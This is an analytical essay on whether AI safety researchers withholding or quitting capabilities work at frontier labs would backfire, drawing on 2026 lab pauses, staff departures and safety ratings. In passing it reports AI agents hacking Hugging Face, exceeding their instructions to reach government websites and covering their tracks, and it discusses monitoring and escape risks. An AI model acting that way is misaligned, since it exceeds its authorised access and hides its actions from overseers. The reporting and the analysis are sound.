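### The labs' own pauses in 2026

Labs have recently slowed their own work, which gives some evidence of how much delay hurts them. After its models hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training where models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. Forlini (2026) reported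 in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

Anthropic was the rival best placed to benefit. It first said that it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But about two weeks later it revealed that, after incidents involving its own systems, it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) set out the similarities between the two companies' accounts. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the situation to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, although the labs had no formal agreement. In late August, 爱范儿 noted that neither company had released a new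 frontier model for nearly two months.

OpenAI's pause is a poor test of what happens when one lab slows down alone. Anthropic was already ahead and paused as well, and any ground OpenAI lost in those weeks is hard to separate from its earlier problems with pretraining.

OpenAI slowed down again in September, after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. It paused training of its most advanced models until October 1 and delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (第一财经, 2026) reports that OpenAI later said slowing down had really hurt its competitive position, but the company has an interest in making that harm look large. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) argued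 that slowing down may be sincere but would also be strategically useful to the frontier labs.

In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the delay doesn't affect the models already on sale. If the safety work isn't ready in January, Anthropic will wait longer.

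In early December 字母榜 wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both halted work on some frontier models. That is true of the past half-year, but readers could easily think both companies had just stopped. The article describes two earlier pauses at OpenAI, the second of which had ended two months before, and Anthropic's postponement. Neither Lotz nor 第一财经 reports a new pause at OpenAI, whose November 30 statement called for shared safety standards and limits on superintelligence. Anthropic has delayed one training run while its other research continues.

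Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland's model gives a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. They can both be right, because Amodei was talking about the start of a single training run, while Lifland's model covers the progress of the whole lab, whose researchers can spend the six weeks on other improvements. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway.

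We can't learn much about *b* from these pauses, because the researchers kept working while some of the training stopped. Another of Anthropic's measures is more like a refusal. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety projects from the teams that work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models). 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) adds that they include several senior technical leads, and that dozens of others had moved in the preceding months. This affects the lab's pace in much the same way as if 100 people had stayed but declined capabilities tasks. If Anthropic had 1,000 capabilities researchers and *b* were 0.5, losing 100 of them would reduce its progress over a year by about 0.6 months' worth.

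Anthropic's management evidently thinks the company can manage that, even though Google DeepMind has made no matching promise. 字母榜 reports that a Google DeepMind representative told a British parliamentary hearing in October that the company had made no commitment to an unconditional pause and saw no need for one. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, credited AI self-improvement for Gemini's recent jump in capability and its faster releases.

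## Who remains after a refusal?

A refusal could slow every lab equally and still leave AI development to less cautious people. This composition effect is the fourth premise of the backfire argument. For example, a team of ten votes on whether to delay a model for more testing. Each member has a caution score from 1 to 10, and anyone who scores 5 or more votes for delay. The three most cautious members then resign.

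| Stage | Scores | Average | Votes for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the resignations | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5.0 | 6 of 10 |
| Three people resign | 6, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3.7 | 3 of 7 |
| The lab hires three others | 6, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 | 3.4 | 3 of 10 |
| Everyone drifts towards the average | 5.5, 4.7, 4.7, 3.9, 3.1, 3.1, 3.1, 2.3, 2.3, 1.5 | 3.4 | 1 of 10 |

Nobody changes their mind in the first three rows, but the majority for delay becomes a minority. In the last row, each person moves a fifth of the way towards the team's average. The average stays the same, but the two people who scored 5 stop voting for delay. This leaves one supporter of delay, who is now isolated and may well leave next.

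The result depends heavily on whom the lab hires. If it had hired three replacements who scored 5, the team would have had six votes for delay again. Labs also don't put releases to a staff vote, so cautious employees have to persuade the people who decide, or worry them by threatening to leave.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or complain (voice). He argued that when quality falls, the people who care most about it are often the first to leave, although their complaints would have been the most useful. If the keenest parents move their children out of a failing state school, the school loses the people most likely to fight for improvements.

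Managers take complaints more seriously from someone who might leave, so Hirschman didn't conclude that people should always stay. He criticised officials who opposed the Vietnam War inside Lyndon Johnson's administration but never resigned over it. Their colleagues got used to their objections and discounted them. He also saw why such people stay. When an organisation's decisions affect everyone, leaving gives no protection from them, so the worse things get, the more reason there seems to be to stay. A researcher who expects an AI catastrophe is in the same position.

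The drift in the last row of the table resembles what Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, described in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007). Physicists can cool a trapped gas by letting the most energetic atoms escape. Yudkowsky thought some cults become more fanatical after a failed prophecy for a similar reason. The doubters leave, and the believers lose the people who were restraining them. He advised tolerating dissenters for longer than seems justified, because once they leave, the group's position shifts and somebody else becomes the outlier.

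Some experimental evidence supports the idea that less scrupulous people would fill the vacancies. In *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber used surveys, wage data and laboratory experiments, and found that work people regard as immoral pays more and that those who care least about acting morally are the most likely to take it. AI labs may not fit this pattern well. Many applicants see nothing wrong with the work, and some of the people who fear AI most apply because they hope to make it safer.

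### A guess about the exchange rate

In August 2026, people on an internet forum argued about how much a partial walkout would gain and lose. An OpenAI safety researcher had proposed a pledge for safety staff, meant to steer them away from work that mostly makes AI more capable. One critic made the familiar objection that labs would replace worried researchers with less worried ones. The critic guessed that if only some of the worried researchers quit, AI progress would slow by 1% and the field's awareness of risk would fall by 10%.

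These percentages are guesses for which the critic gave no data, but they are at least compatible. In the model of a lab's pace used above, with *b* at 0.5, a 1% slowdown means that about 2% of researchers have left. If all of them were safety-minded, the safety-minded share would fall by a tenth if it started at about 17%. With *b* at 0.1, the same slowdown would require about 10% of researchers to leave, and roughly half of the field would have to be safety-minded at the start for their share to fall by a tenth, which is hard to believe.

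A 1% slowdown is less than four days a year, but we can't tell whether that delay is worth the lost awareness without knowing what the awareness would have achieved. The critic imagined a world in which many worried people had quit years ago. In that world, the 2026 accidents with AI agents would have happened about a year later, at labs that disclosed less and never pushed for regulation or a pause. That delay is much longer than four days a year, but the critic still thinks it isn't worth having.

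An opponent answered that the critic had compared quitting with the wrong alternative, because people who leave can put the same effort into fighting the lab from outside. The opponent thought Daniel Kokotajlo had done more good by leaving OpenAI than he could have done by staying, and wanted a society-wide campaign, like the one against nuclear power, that would make talented people ashamed to join the AI industry. The critic did not dispute most of this, but still thought it was a mistake to discourage the researchers who care about the risk.

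Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and quit in April 2024. According to the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Willison, the company's exit agreement at the time banned departing employees from ever criticising it, and anyone who refused to sign could lose shares that were probably worth millions. Kokotajlo refused, and OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios and policy proposals, including a plan for delaying superintelligence that was discussed on a Lawfare podcast.

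That is an impressive record, but nobody knows what Kokotajlo would have achieved by staying, and most people who leave a lab don't become well-known critics of it. We can also learn little about withheld labour from his case, since losing a governance researcher does almost nothing to slow a lab's next model. His case does show that someone can leave and keep complaining, a combination missing from the simplest version of Hirschman's argument.

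A 2023 forum post, *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, had already made the critic's case at greater length and extended it to governments. It argued that politicians take the danger seriously because leading AI researchers do. If everyone who worried about AI avoided the field, the remaining experts would agree there was no danger, and governments would see no reason to order a pause.

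This argument is stronger against staying out of the field than against leaving it, because researchers who leave after becoming well known keep their reputations. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, and a few weeks later he was the first signatory listed on the best-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

### OpenAI after the departures of 2024

OpenAI provides the nearest thing to a test. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do most human work, and that only about 16 were left in August 2024. Kokotajlo said that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were giving up one by one. Both figures depend on who counts as an AGI safety researcher.

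Fourteen people left a company that had employed 770 the previous autumn, so the departures can hardly have changed its average level of caution. But those who left included nearly half of the specialists, among them the two leaders of the team responsible for controlling superintelligent AI. OpenAI then dissolved that team. Some of those who stayed moved to other teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI also set up a safety and security committee and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board.

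Kokotajlo, a critic who had already left, described something like the drift in the table. He said the majority view and employees' incentives shaped what counted as reasonable inside a lab, so companies naturally concluded that humanity would benefit if they won the race. He also complained that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what safety researchers could publish. By his account, the culture had begun to change before the boardroom crisis of November 2023, so the departures were at least partly a result of that change.

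It's hard to say what effect the departures of safety staff from OpenAI had. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and in the autumn a security company reported that the agents had covered their tracks after getting into government websites. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) also mentions security incidents involving models from Anthropic and Google. Anthropic had no comparable departures and had hired some of the people who left OpenAI. If losing safety staff had been the main cause of such incidents, Anthropic should have done much better.

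OpenAI's politics moved in the opposite direction to the one the composition argument would predict. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models. Two years later it backed state bills on transparency and independent audits. By then its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was writing that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd", in a post that Willison (2026) quotes.

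One reason may be that OpenAI has hired so many people since the boardroom crisis. In a company growing that fast, how cautious the workforce is depends much more on whom the company hires than on whom it loses. A refusal would do lasting damage mainly if it discouraged cautious people from applying.

Most of those who left didn't mean to protest, according to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In the discussion under his *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he said that most of the leavers he had talked to found their companies unpleasant to work at and thought their research would go better elsewhere. Another participant counted about six who had strongly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. This mix of quiet and openly critical departures creates less public pressure than an organised refusal would.

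### What insiders achieved in 2026

The people who stayed, and those who joined later, had a good deal of influence in 2026. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes a small group of elite researchers who challenged their executives and complicated the companies' dealings with Washington. After some researchers openly criticised a pro-AI political group, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped his plan to give it another $25 million. Researchers and other employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California.

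The employees had an interest in claiming credit. OpenAI's spokesperson told Curi that the company based its policy positions on what it saw in its own technology, and other sources pointed to the public backlash against AI. Executives also expected some regulation anyway, so they had reason to help shape it. But a source close to the Trump administration, who had no wish to flatter the researchers, complained that they had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington.

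None of these victories slowed capabilities work, but a lab would lose such victories if its cautious researchers walked out. They also depended partly on the possibility of a walkout. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. As Hirschman would have expected, researchers had a strong voice inside the labs because they could credibly threaten to leave. A mass refusal would carry out that threat, leaving the researchers with only whatever influence they had from outside.

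Jacob Coxon combined exit and voice when he resigned from Anthropic in September. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so his departure, unlike Kokotajlo's, was a loss of capabilities labour. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt they had to win the race because no rival would be as careful.

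Two senior colleagues supported Coxon publicly without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. He also said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the more senior employees were more worried.

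Coxon's resignation gave people who shared the same worries an occasion to speak, and the argument soon spread to OpenAI. Mikita Balesni wrote there that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Jasmine Wang warned about the dangers of rushing towards AI that improves itself. Lawmakers also took notice, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On September 12, five days after Coxon's announcement, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. The hacking incidents had already put OpenAI under pressure, so this change can't be credited to Coxon alone.

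Coxon's complaint may also weaken the case for cautious researchers staying. If Coxon and Marks are right, Anthropic has many people who understand the danger, including some near the top, and is racing anyway. Marks attributed this to commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A more cautious workforce may therefore make a lab only slightly more cautious, in which case losing some cautious researchers would do less harm. Opponents of refusal can point to Anthropic's pauses and its greater openness to evaluators as signs that its researchers' caution has some effect.

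### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. They were Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang managed safety programmes and, according to their joint letter, had coined the word "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety could catch up. Three weeks earlier, Korbak had written about being unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so.

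Their accounts differ from OpenAI's. Korbak said a manager had blamed the way Korbak communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni reported a similar conversation and denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang's offence was apparently reading an executive's email. Wang said OpenAI had given Wang access to the inbox for recruiting, and that the IT department had never acted on a request to remove that access.

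OpenAI told NPR that all three fired researchers had broken its policies more than once, that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to KSL's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*, the company had found a significant breach of trust that the three had left out of their letter. OpenAI didn't publish the details, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

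In the letter the three warned that their dismissal was making colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use it as an excuse to cut back its work with METR. The second fear has not come true so far. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four groups that would work inside the company, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication. The effect on the remaining staff is harder to see from outside. In late November Mills still found many worried OpenAI employees willing to talk, but they spoke anonymously.

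A dismissal changes who remains at a lab in the same way a resignation does. Cautious employees can keep their jobs by following the rules on confidential information if OpenAI's account is right, but if the three are right, even authorised contact with an outside evaluator can cost someone their job. Either way, OpenAI lost two of the people who had helped outsiders find out what its agents had done, and the critic in the August exchange most wanted to keep such people inside the labs.

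### Ten people at a careless lab

In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris imagined a company that professes concern about the dangers of AI but does little about them, with only ten employees who are seriously worried about losing control of it. Shlegeris thought these ten could still reduce the risk substantially by gathering evidence of dangerous behaviour, doing safety research and installing measures that made it harder for an AI to escape. Since they would have little influence, their measures would have to require few resources and be easy for everyone else to live with, so that management found it simpler to leave the ten alone than to fire them. People at other organisations could help by developing methods for them to use.

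Several commenters thought this too optimistic. One, who drew on experience at Google, said that almost nothing useful can be done without making somebody else's work harder, but thought that checking records of the AI's activity after the fact might be an exception. Shlegeris had imagined the ten with 3% of the company's computing power. The commenter expected about 0.3%, because ten people would be 1% of a research staff of 1,000 and management would value their work less than other people's, but still thought this would be enough for some useful safety work.

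A company could also keep the ten away from its most sensitive projects, or decide that worried people cause trouble and stop hiring them. A company that had just lost 50 researchers to a walkout might well screen out worried applicants, and the change in the makeup of its staff would then last long after it had filled the vacancies.

If Shlegeris is right that ten safety-minded people are much better than none, each additional one probably matters less than the one before. Shlegeris said that so many people at Anthropic would try to put safety measures in place that one more adds relatively little. He usually advised people not to leave companies with very few safety staff, though the advice depended on each person's skills.

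In the earlier example with two labs, the resignations reduce the safety-minded share much more at the careful lab. But the 200 safety-minded people left there can still do most of what 400 could, while the rival, with only 50, may be closer to having nobody to run a basic safety check. The few resignations at the careless lab could therefore do the most damage, even though the many at the careful lab would get the attention. A refusal could avoid much of this harm by exempting people whose job is to keep existing systems under control.

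### Staying while declining the work

Supporters of refusal can argue that researchers who decline capabilities tasks without leaving avoid most of the composition effect. That depends largely on whether the lab lets them stay. The three people OpenAI dismissed hadn't refused any work, so their case is only indirect evidence. But openly declining assigned tasks gives an employer a much clearer reason for dismissal than a dispute about confidential information does. American law protects many strikes over pay and working conditions, but generally not employees who stay on the job and refuse part of it. A lab could easily fire three researchers but would hesitate to fire 200 at once.

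Someone could avoid the confrontation by secretly doing poor work, which a forum post called *OpenAI employees now is the time to stop doing good work* urged. A commenter objected that staying to do bad work is dishonest and so needs a far better justification than quitting. It would also undermine the purpose of staying, because managers who suspected their cautious employees of sabotage would have good reason to keep them away from important decisions.

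Researchers who refuse can lose influence even if nobody gets fired. A commenter on another post, *Safety researchers should take public stance*, who favours working inside the labs, argued that people who want a ban on advanced AI have little reason to be there, while those who hope for gradual improvements may harm their cause if they take stands that make them lose influence with their colleagues. A researcher who declines capabilities work but stays at the lab is trying to combine the two approaches, and may get less from each.

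Moving to a safety team with the manager's agreement is the least risky way to refuse. The lab's average caution stays the same, but the team that builds the models becomes less cautious on average. If the three most cautious members of the team of ten transfer to safety work, the team left behind is the same as if they had resigned. Those who transferred can still object to a release, but they no longer see the daily decisions about how to train the model or hear about problems before anyone writes them up. The critic in the August exchange went further, arguing that the people who decide how safe AI is will largely be those willing to do capabilities work.

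The division between the two kinds of work is also unreliable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it to make models do what people want, but it also helped turn models into products people would pay for. Paul Christiano, one of its developers, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing in part that researchers learn how to put safety ideas into practice by working on problems like this. He thought it would be a mistake for them to avoid every problem whose solution would make AI more useful.

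A commenter on the same post believed that RLHF had removed an obstacle to commercial AI. The commenter noted that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, had cared about safety, and guessed that he wouldn't have done the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would have this effect. If so, a safety-minded researcher sped up the race without intending to. Someone who leaves a capabilities team to work on another method like RLHF may delay AI by much less than they expect.

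Job titles don't reliably show who works on safety either. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* complained that 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser that many safety-minded people use, advertised some lab jobs that didn't focus on safety at all and looked more like lobbying or engineering support. The organisation removed one of the listings after the complaint.

The researcher who proposed the pledge in August wanted it to rule out improving RLHF directly, but considered it acceptable to study how models exploit flaws in the ratings that RLHF relies on, as the researcher had done. The researcher also considered asking signers to talk often with people outside the labs who had good judgement on safety. Someone who compares their views with those of outsiders is less likely to drift towards the average view of the colleagues who remain.

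## Does it matter which lab is ahead?

The months that a careful lab loses in a refusal matter only if the world is safer with that lab in front. Many people at careful labs think it is, and some work there for that reason. In the simplest version of their argument, a lab with a three-month lead can spend two months testing a model and fixing its faults, and still release it before anyone else. A lab that is level with its rivals would lose customers and investment by taking the same two months, so it has more reason to cut the testing short.

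Amodei, whose company would benefit most if people accepted the argument, puts more weight on influence on other labs. Anthropic's founders hoped to start a "race to the top", in which one company shows that responsible practices are possible and others feel pressure to match them. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, Amodei writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Other labs can also adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and its public risk analyses help outsiders oversee the industry.

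Access for outside evaluators is probably the best recent example of one lab influencing another. OpenAI might have offered less in September if Anthropic hadn't already promised evaluators the kind of access that employees have.

A leading lab can also press for regulation, and legislators can't easily dismiss it as a sore loser. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It has long asked for mandatory risk assessments. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted that a draft bill the company had circulated was better than no bill at all, because it would have overridden so much state law. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

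Most of these benefits don't require a lab to be first. A lab that slips to second place by a month can still publish research, let evaluators in and lobby for regulation. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. The backfire argument is about a careful lab losing ground, so it should count only the benefit lost when that lab falls from first place to second, which is much smaller than the whole benefit of having the lab.

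### What a careful leader costs

Amodei also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. When a careful lab releases a better model, its rivals have to respond, and investors see a chance to profit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company calling for slower progress was the one winning. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, had made a profit two quarters in a row and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf was willing to accept that Amodei's concern was genuine, but didn't think the industry should police itself.

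A reputation for caution also draws people into capabilities work. Some of Anthropic's recruits would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google, so hiring them only moves their labour between labs. But an unknown number may have been willing to build frontier models only at a company they trusted. If Anthropic hadn't existed, they would have done something else, and AI would have advanced a little more slowly.

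A leading lab loses a month of its lead for every month it delays a model for extra testing. One writer on an effective altruism forum expects careful labs to keep falling behind. In this view, as researchers discover that models need more safeguards, careful labs adopt them and slow down, while reckless labs ignore them. The reckless labs' more capable models then attract more investment and help those labs build better ones, so the gap widens. The writer proposes regulation that binds every lab. If the writer is right, a careful lab will lose its lead anyway unless governments act, and a refusal would only make that happen sooner.

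Which lab comes first may make little difference. Suppose a careful lab builds a dangerous kind of AI with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a careless lab builds the same kind two months later with a 20% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 28%, and it would be 28% if the careless lab had gone first. The order matters only if the first lab can use its lead to reduce the risk from the second. One way would be to use its AI for defence, and Amodei thinks well-built AI systems will be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. But two months seems a short time to set up such a defence.

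Anyone who mainly wants dangerous AI to arrive later has a reason to slow whichever lab is ahead, even if it is the careful one, because slowing the labs behind it doesn't delay the most advanced AI.

### Grace's games

People who fear that a careless rival will win are picturing an arms race, and Grace questioned whether AI is one. In Grace's model of an arms race, two players each choose whether to build weapons. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player with more weapons takes ten units from the other. Building is the better choice whatever the other player does.

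Grace then changed the rules so that if either player builds, both lose ten units. Neither player has a reason to build, even if the other is certain to, because building would only add one unit to the ten they will lose anyway. This is roughly the position of someone who thinks advanced AI means near-certain death.

Few people are that pessimistic, so Grace also considered a game in which both players face a 50% chance of disaster if either one builds. If they survive, a lone builder still takes ten units from the other. The table gives one player's expected result.

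| | The other player builds | The other player doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Don't build | −10 | 0 |

Each player now does best by copying the other, building if the other builds and holding back if the other holds back.

The kind of game depends on *p*, the chance of disaster. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which is better than nothing only if *p* is below 45%. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10, so building is better if *p* is below 90%. On these payoffs, someone who puts the risk at 10%, as several researchers inside the labs roughly do, should build whatever the rival does.

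But in these payoffs, human extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. Grace admits that the numbers are made up and that extinction should count for far more than ten times the expense of building AI. If a disaster is worth −100 instead of −10, building alone is worth 9 − 110*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below about 8%. The 90% figure doesn't change. Someone who expects a 10% chance of catastrophe should then hold back if the rival does, but should still build if the rival is going to build regardless. In the game, a second builder also adds no danger, which favours building.

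Grace's more elaborate model lets each side divide its effort between safety and capabilities, and lets some of the safety work help the other side. In one example, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking the world into something mediocre. The rival puts everything into capabilities. If the more responsible lab puts everything into safety, it gives up its 50% chance of being first, and only half of its safety work carries over to the rival. In the model, the lab should still put all its effort into safety, even though these conditions seem to favor racing. Getting a rival that is certain to win halfway to full safety is better than having an even chance of winning without any safety work.

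Grace doesn't think the models are very good, and the answer changes with the numbers used. The example also supports only one kind of refusal, in which a researcher moves from capabilities to safety work and publishes it. That is roughly the choice that comes out best in the model. Leaving the field slows the careful lab without helping its rivals to be safer.

The example also poses a problem for Amodei's case. If other labs readily adopt the safety research Anthropic publishes, they become safer too, and it matters less which lab wins. Anthropic's lead is most valuable if its rivals ignore its research, but then one of the main benefits Amodei claims for the company disappears.

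### Closing a frontier lab on purpose

A forum essay from 2026 argued that a frontier AI company, no matter which, should close and announce that powerful AI could end the human race and that it doesn't want to be responsible. The author thought governments would find it hard to ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that did this. At least three AI companies had said they might prefer to slow down but that others would carry on recklessly, and the closure would show them that somebody was willing to stop. The author didn't expect one closure to solve the coordination problem, but thought it a better plan than racing ahead while doing a little safety research.

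An obvious objection is that a careful company that closes can't do any more safety research. The author replied that the companies' research wasn't doing much to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, and suggested as a milder alternative that the company could stop building more capable models and spend its whole budget on safety research and coordination until the money ran out. Some say that safety research requires frontier models, but the author answered that much of it can use existing models and that the company could negotiate access to its rivals' latest ones. Rivals might grant access, but they would have little reason to let it delay their own plans.

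The author also believed that Anthropic could legally shut itself down because it is a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit), but was less sure about OpenAI. A commenter thought that the wider public would take only those two companies seriously, and would assume that a weaker lab that closed had failed and was making excuses. The commenter added that companies preparing to sell shares were unlikely to believe they ought to close.

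A mass refusal at Anthropic would send a weaker signal than a closure, because the company would carry on with whoever remained. A refusal would also do less harm if nobody else reacted. In that case, closing Anthropic would delay the frontier by no more than the company's lead, and the world would lose its most careful lab. The essay's case therefore depends almost entirely on how governments and other companies would respond to a closure, and no frontier lab has tried one.

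### How much do the labs differ?

A careful lab's lead matters little if its rivals are nearly as careful. The latest independent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that published a well-known call for an AI pause in 2023. Seven experts graded nine companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3. They used evidence collected up to June 3, 2026, so the grades don't reflect the hacking of Hugging Face or the pauses that followed.

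| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
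| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Anthropic came first, but only 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI. Its lead came largely from governance, information sharing and current harms, three categories the table leaves out. The category most relevant to the backfire argument is existential safety, which covers research and planning to keep control of very capable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both scored D+ in it. The institute notes that companies may market themselves as safer than others even when they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

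The safety gap between Anthropic and xAI is more than five times as large as the one between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. So it matters a great deal which rival would take the lead. If Anthropic lost a month or two, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would be much better placed to take it than xAI, which seems to be several months behind.

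The grades can't be converted into chances of catastrophe. They are based mainly on public documents and what companies say about themselves, and xAI didn't answer the institute's questionnaire. The institute acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe from outside. If Anthropic's main strength is that its staff take the danger seriously, the real gap could be wider than the gap in scores.

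The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to stop on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement. Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending partly on what its competitors did. This is bad news for people who want a careful lab in front, because a leader that stops only when its competitors do may never use its lead for safety. However, Anthropic has since postponed a training run without waiting for anyone else.

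### Inside the highest-rated lab

In August Anthropic published a risk report covering the period up to mid-July. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their makers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

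Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but removed nothing.

If Anthropic's models were safe in July mainly because their capabilities were limited, a less careful lab with equally limited models would have been nearly as safe. That protection shrinks at every lab as models improve. Anthropic's safeguards may prove much better than its rivals' once safety depends on them, but METR's review covers only one company, so it can't show whether they will.

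Anthropic has also had trouble keeping to its own standards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated AI research, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse, from May 2025 to April 2026, in the filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

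We know about these problems largely because Anthropic disclosed them or let outsiders look. A lab that publishes little may have worse problems that nobody has heard of, so Anthropic's published faults don't show that it is no safer than its rivals. Earlier in the year Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI, took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the danger of AI agents going rogue inside the companies.

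Researchers can't yet measure the gap directly. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for testing whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Anyone who says one lab is twice as safe as another is therefore relying on judgement.

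That judgement depends on how hard it is to keep control of advanced AI. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great to people who believe the main requirements are competent operations and real concern for safety, but that things look grim for everyone to people who think the problems go well beyond that. Even a careless lab will probably succeed if the problem is easy, and a careful one will probably fail if it is extremely hard. A careful lab's lead is most valuable between these extremes, where its extra effort decides the outcome.

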